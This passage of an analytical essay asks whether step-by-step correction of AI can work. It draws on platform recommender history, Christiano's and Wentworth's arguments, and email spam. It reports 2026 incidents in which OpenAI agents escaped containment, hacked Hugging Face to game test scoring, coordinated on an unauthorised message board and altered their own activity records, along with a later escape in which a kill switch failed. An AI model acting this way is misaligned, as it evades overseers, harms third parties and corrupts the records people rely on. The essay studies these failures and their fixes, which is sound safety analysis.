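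Tracing harms to their causes was harder still, as in the disputes over Facebook's part in Myanmar's violence and social media's part in teenage depression. But companies and courts have acted without a full explanation. The New Mexico judge banned recommending minors' accounts to adults without knowing how many crimes this would prevent. The premise is therefore too strong if it requires proof of the cause, because an operator only needs a change that is likely to help.

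Companies can usually reverse a change to their software, but they can't always reverse its effects. When Gauthier and colleagues turned off X's ranking, people's political opinions did not move back. Deaths and stolen savings are even harder to reverse.

Harm can grow while a company investigates. Suppose a fraudulent post has reached 1,000 people and its audience doubles every four days. A platform that responds after eight days stops it at 4,000 people. If the audience doubles every day, a response after eight days stops it at 256,000, and the platform would have to act within two days to keep the figure at 4,000. AI could speed up both the spread of harm and its detection, so the outcome depends on which it speeds up more.

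The record most clearly supports the condition about willingness. Meta limited how much revenue one anti-fraud team could cost it and disbanded another that was getting results. In both cases, the company knew about the problem and had a remedy that worked. More capable software was not the obstacle, although a company can lose more by restricting a more valuable product.

Leaks and lawsuits tend to expose problems that staff had already written about and miss harms that nobody at the company noticed, so known cases may exaggerate the role of companies' unwillingness to fix problems.

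### Why corrections might stop working

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, predicts in *What failure looks like* (2019) that corrections will work for a while and then fail. He first distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages and keep the one that works. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he reached a good decision.

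Machine learning can try enormous numbers of strategies, so Christiano expects it to favour easily measured goals even more than institutions already do. He expects people to notice when a proxy goes wrong, improve it and add restrictions. Eventually the system will become too complex for them to choose those restrictions by reasoning, and they will have to use trial and error there too, guided by another measurable goal. A police force might then reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, while the metrics meant to catch this also improve. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a time.

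Platforms have reached the stage of improving proxies and adding restrictions. Christiano expects correction to break down when systems become too complex for anyone to understand, but the record includes no platform that complex. Facebook's staff could usually work out why a fix had failed, as they did when halving posts' scores had little effect.

Christiano's other concern is that training might produce AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, because performing well helps it gain influence. If developers gave more power to systems that seemed trustworthy, it would have a reason to seem trustworthy. Christiano compares efforts to suppress these systems to an immune system, and they work only while the suppressor can outthink them. He does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking, but considers it very plausible by default. Successful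 corrections could also hide the danger, because developers who deal with small failures well may never see a medium-sized one that would lead people to pay for a deeper solution.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) starts from the fact that most engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth thinks that humanity will probably survive if this works for AI, and therefore that researchers should concentrate on the cases in which it doesn't. This argument about where to direct effort could be right even if those cases are unlikely.

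Sometimes a correction hides the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but also make the software fail silently. Wentworth argues that training a model on human ratings has the same flaw, because it rewards mistakes that the raters overlook. The filter that Williams and colleagues tried had a similar effect, because the chatbot replaced its lies about failed bookings with subtler discouragement.

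Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a generator does not raise the question. Leaded petrol is a real example. Engines ran better with it, and laboratory tests could not reveal damage that took decades of widespread use to appear. Facebook's short ranking experiments had a milder version of this weakness because some effects on user activity reversed only after months or years.

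Wentworth also adopts Christiano's point about measurement. Engineers in other fields generally know what they want, but working out what people want from AI is part of the problem. Consulting experts helps only if the person choosing them can tell good experts from bad ones.

One objection is that organisations have always hidden problems, and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. Whether this reply holds depends on how much damage a future AI could do before anyone corrected it. Platform history can't settle that, because people could still investigate and change the systems after even the worst disasters.

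### Creating the conditions for correction

Developers can try to make correction safer instead of assuming they must get everything right the first time. They can contain a model while studying it, examine its internal workings, and keep some tests they never use for training. Such tests address part of Wentworth's worry about hidden problems.

Suppose each faulty version of a model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. A team that tries 20 faulty versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the team then runs a second, separate test with the same 5% error rate on a version that passed, and abandons the project if that version fails, the chance of approving a faulty model falls to about 3%. This assumes the errors are independent, but a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass both tests for the same reason.

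*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, considers a fairly powerful AI that already accepts human correction in situations resembling its training. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* gives rough chances that each of three problems would ruin an attempt to improve it step by step: 25% for a sudden jump in capability, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about the goal. If the problems are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

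0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.1125, or about 11%.

These numbers are guesses, and the essay calls building such a system reckless. It disputes only the claim that step-by-step correction is certain to fail. A commenter objected that training on behaviour can teach an AI to sound as if it is searching its own mind for bad intentions without making it do so. The author compared this to teaching algebra, where a teacher cannot see understanding directly but can set harder questions, remove ways of cheating and become more confident with each correct answer. The commenter thought people who rely on such indirect evidence usually misjudge what they are measuring. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much anyone can learn from behaviour, and better ways of inspecting a model's internal workings could help resolve it.

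Christiano is also less pessimistic about laboratory work than the 2019 essay might suggest. He has argued that researchers can almost certainly study some forms of AI cheating in advance and clearly measure whether a remedy works.

### Resilience and gradual deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who simulated how demotion affects a post's reach, argue against treating advanced AI as a problem that developers must solve in advance. They say AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when its abilities improve fast. They favour resilience, which means preparing before a harm occurs so that it does less damage.

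Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model often lacks the information needed to identify a dangerous request. A persuasive email may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They would therefore put many of the defences outside the model, such as in email filters and the security of the systems that criminals attack. The European Commission's proposal that Meta exchange warning signs with banks follows the same reasoning, since a bank might still stop a victim's payment when Meta's software has missed the scam.

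Slow adoption gives less protection against harm that begins inside an AI company before it releases the model. It also doesn't help if competitors quickly adopt a dangerous system to gain an advantage. But resilience could still limit the damage in both cases if the people and systems under attack have good defences of their own.

AI companies make a related argument that releasing models in stages lets a company learn from mistakes while they are still limited and gives everyone else time to adapt. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that, despite extensive testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. Its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) names "iterative deployment" as one of the foundations of its safety framework. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company recommends a similar approach to lawmakers, with some safeguards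 now and stronger ones as experience accumulates.

The ChatGPT rollback shows how gradual deployment can work. Users noticed the flattery quickly, and OpenAI still had an older model to restore. Gradual deployment is less useful for harms that take years to appear or that occur before deployment. It also gives companies a commercial reason to call a release a safety measure, although that does not make the argument for gradual deployment wrong.

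### How much harm was there to correct?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that recommenders were a good example of harmful AI. In comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, Shah pointed out that two of its four sources for harm were news articles, a third studied what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was about phones reducing people's cognitive capacity, which might have nothing to do with recommendations. Shah was not convinced that recommenders were harmless either. This criticism prompted Vendrov and Nixon's 2021 concession, although they said their main argument did not depend on those harms.

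A company that rejects an expensive fix may be acting reasonably if the harm is small or imaginary. A fix can also cause harm of its own. Shah imagined a recommender that let people say in plain language what they wanted, and people using it to find endless evidence that their political opponents were terrible.

The paired-account tests on YouTube and the 2020 experiments on Facebook partly support Shah's caution. The evidence is better for fraudulent advertising and for recommendations of children's accounts to predators, where internal documents describe both the harm and the company's role. An argument from platform history is stronger when it uses those two cases than when it uses radicalisation.

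### Email spam, a contest that defenders mostly won

Email providers' successive fixes for spam have mostly worked over the decades. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, stopping nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If it missed 0.1%, about 15 million would still have reached people daily. Spammers are also still trying, and the security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of the email sent in 2024 as spam.

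Filters succeed partly by making spam unprofitable. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They found that nearly 350 million pharmacy advertisements led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. When sales are that rare, a small improvement in filtering can make a campaign lose money.

Spam meets the conditions for correction unusually well. Users see and report it, which gives providers a constant supply of labelled examples. A provider can update its filter for everyone at once, and people can usually recover a message blocked by mistake. Most importantly, Gmail earns nothing from the spammers it blocks, whereas Meta loses revenue when it blocks a fraudulent advertiser, and this difference in incentives may explain more than the difference in technology.

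A spammer has to reach millions of people, which makes spam easier to detect. A fraudster who writes to one carefully chosen employee is harder to detect and can do great damage with a single message. A dangerous AI agent might be more like the fraudster than the spammer, so success against spam does not guarantee success against such agents.

### How AI agents differ from recommenders

A recommender mostly selects from existing posts, while an AI agent can take a series of actions, such as writing and running programs, to reach a goal. Facebook's ranking software did not hide its behaviour from engineers. An agent might hide its actions if doing so helped it reach its goal, and engineers would then be trying to correct a system that was working against them.

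The distinction is not absolute. In the same discussion, Vendrov and Nixon argued that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to increase a reward, and that these systems could carry out new sequences of actions. Shah thought most such systems just repeated what had worked before. A commenter on *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* noted that Facebook had tested a form of reinforcement learning on its notifications, which suggests at least some short-term planning. None of this shows that a recommender has deliberately deceived its operator.

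Most of the adversaries on platforms were also human. They needed wages and time, and governments could impose sanctions on them. AI agents can work in far larger numbers and share a discovery almost immediately. But defenders can use AI too, and a company controls the computers its own agents run on, which is a kind of control platforms never had over Doppelganger's operators.

AI developers can also test a model before releasing it, run it repeatedly in the same situation and inspect its internal activity. Platforms seldom used such advantages, and Facebook could not repeat the events of 2017 in Myanmar with a different feed. Platforms did test their changes, but mainly for effects on engagement, and they had weak commercial reasons to look for other effects. By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities until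 it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For the most dangerous level of capability, it also requires safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists similar commitments at other companies, including conditions for halting development.

Such tests can create false confidence. Vendrov and Nixon hoped that work on recommenders would help with more advanced AI, but warned that methods that work on recommenders might fail beyond some level of capability. By then, people might trust AI with more decisions because earlier systems had behaved well. Testing a dangerous model also requires running it, so the test has to be safe.

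### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal research prototype, when agents running on them escaped their test environment. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how slowly OpenAI found out.

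| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the attack begins |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal OpenAI tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

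OpenAI identified its agents 12 days after the main attack began and a week after it peaked. The victim announced the break-in before OpenAI did, just as outsiders often discovered harms on platforms before the companies did. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. This is close to Wentworth's worry about not knowing what to look for, except that OpenAI knew what kind of behaviour was dangerous and misjudged where it would occur.

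METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined what the agents were trying to do and identified 1,200 that had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Of these, 700 joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving its problems as intended. According to Forlini, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The agents also altered records of their own activity. No recommender in the platform record had behaved like this.

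OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on tasks that might be impossible. The hardest 22% of the tasks accounted for 93% of those discussed on the message board. The agents were pursuing a high score by means their developers had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Milder forms are common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, including downplaying problems in their work.

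### The August fixes and the September escape

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold. The company had also stopped some research immediately after the incident and restarted each part only when it judged that part safe.

Its changes addressed several different failures:

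| Change | What it is meant to affect |
|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of agents from the internet and internal networks | How far an agent can get |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | How soon OpenAI notices |
| An alert within 30 minutes, then a pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 | How soon OpenAI responds |
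| Better reward models and more training for honesty | Whether agents try to cheat |

The measures in the first three rows limit the consequences of the agents' behaviour without trying to change it. They are useful even if nobody understands the cause, but they leave the agents with the same reason to look for a way out. Only the changes to training address that reason. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

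The time limits are also less strict than they seem. The 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system detects something concerning, so they do not limit how long an agent can go undetected. Part of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in that reasoning.

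OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, which leaves out any that went unnoticed. Patching may also teach a model to avoid known tricks without teaching it to do the task as intended. Training for honesty could address the cause more directly, but if raters reward answers that only seem honest, it could also produce the hidden problems Wentworth describes. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders tell which has happened.

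METR wants companies to systematically investigate the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, which are much better evidence about causes than outsiders have usually had from platforms. But OpenAI asked them to study only the week from 7 to 13 July, and its own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

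OpenAI was more willing to spend money on safety than Meta had been in several of the cases above. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, and it also accepted delays to research. But it had stronger reasons to act, because its agents had attacked another company and it earned no money from the attack, whereas Meta earns money from fraudulent advertisements.

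The August changes did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that day, a much faster response than in July, and resumed on 1 October. Two incidents involving different models are too few to establish whether OpenAI's defences are improving faster than its models.

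While the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed doing more before problems occur. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called such a safety case an aspiration because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve.

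OpenAI's rules of 18 November, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, cover research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The rules respond directly to the failures of July and September and reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone intervenes, but they don't remove what leads it to try to escape.

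One of the July investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. This echoes Christiano's concern about warnings, but the September escape shows that smaller failures can continue after a large one. How much people can learn from them depends on whether companies detect and report them.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Without waiting for an incident, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails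 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei had already called for slower AI development in September.

This precaution did not depend on anyone seeing a harm first, but it may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing other research. Lifland thinks the model used for this estimate puts the delay slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose part of its lead without the whole field slowing much.

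Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for legislation would delay it by about two months. These estimates come from a model of progress that nobody can yet test, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain.

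Lifland thinks developers need many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, and he would pause research while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Both support several smaller measures, including placing independent evaluators inside companies and letting governments block dangerous training or releases.

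A fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce than the general changes to Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms that the New Mexico judge refused to order, because an inspector could check when a company began using a model. For now, Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary, and the company can abandon it, as Facebook abandoned most of its known emergency measures after the 2020 election.
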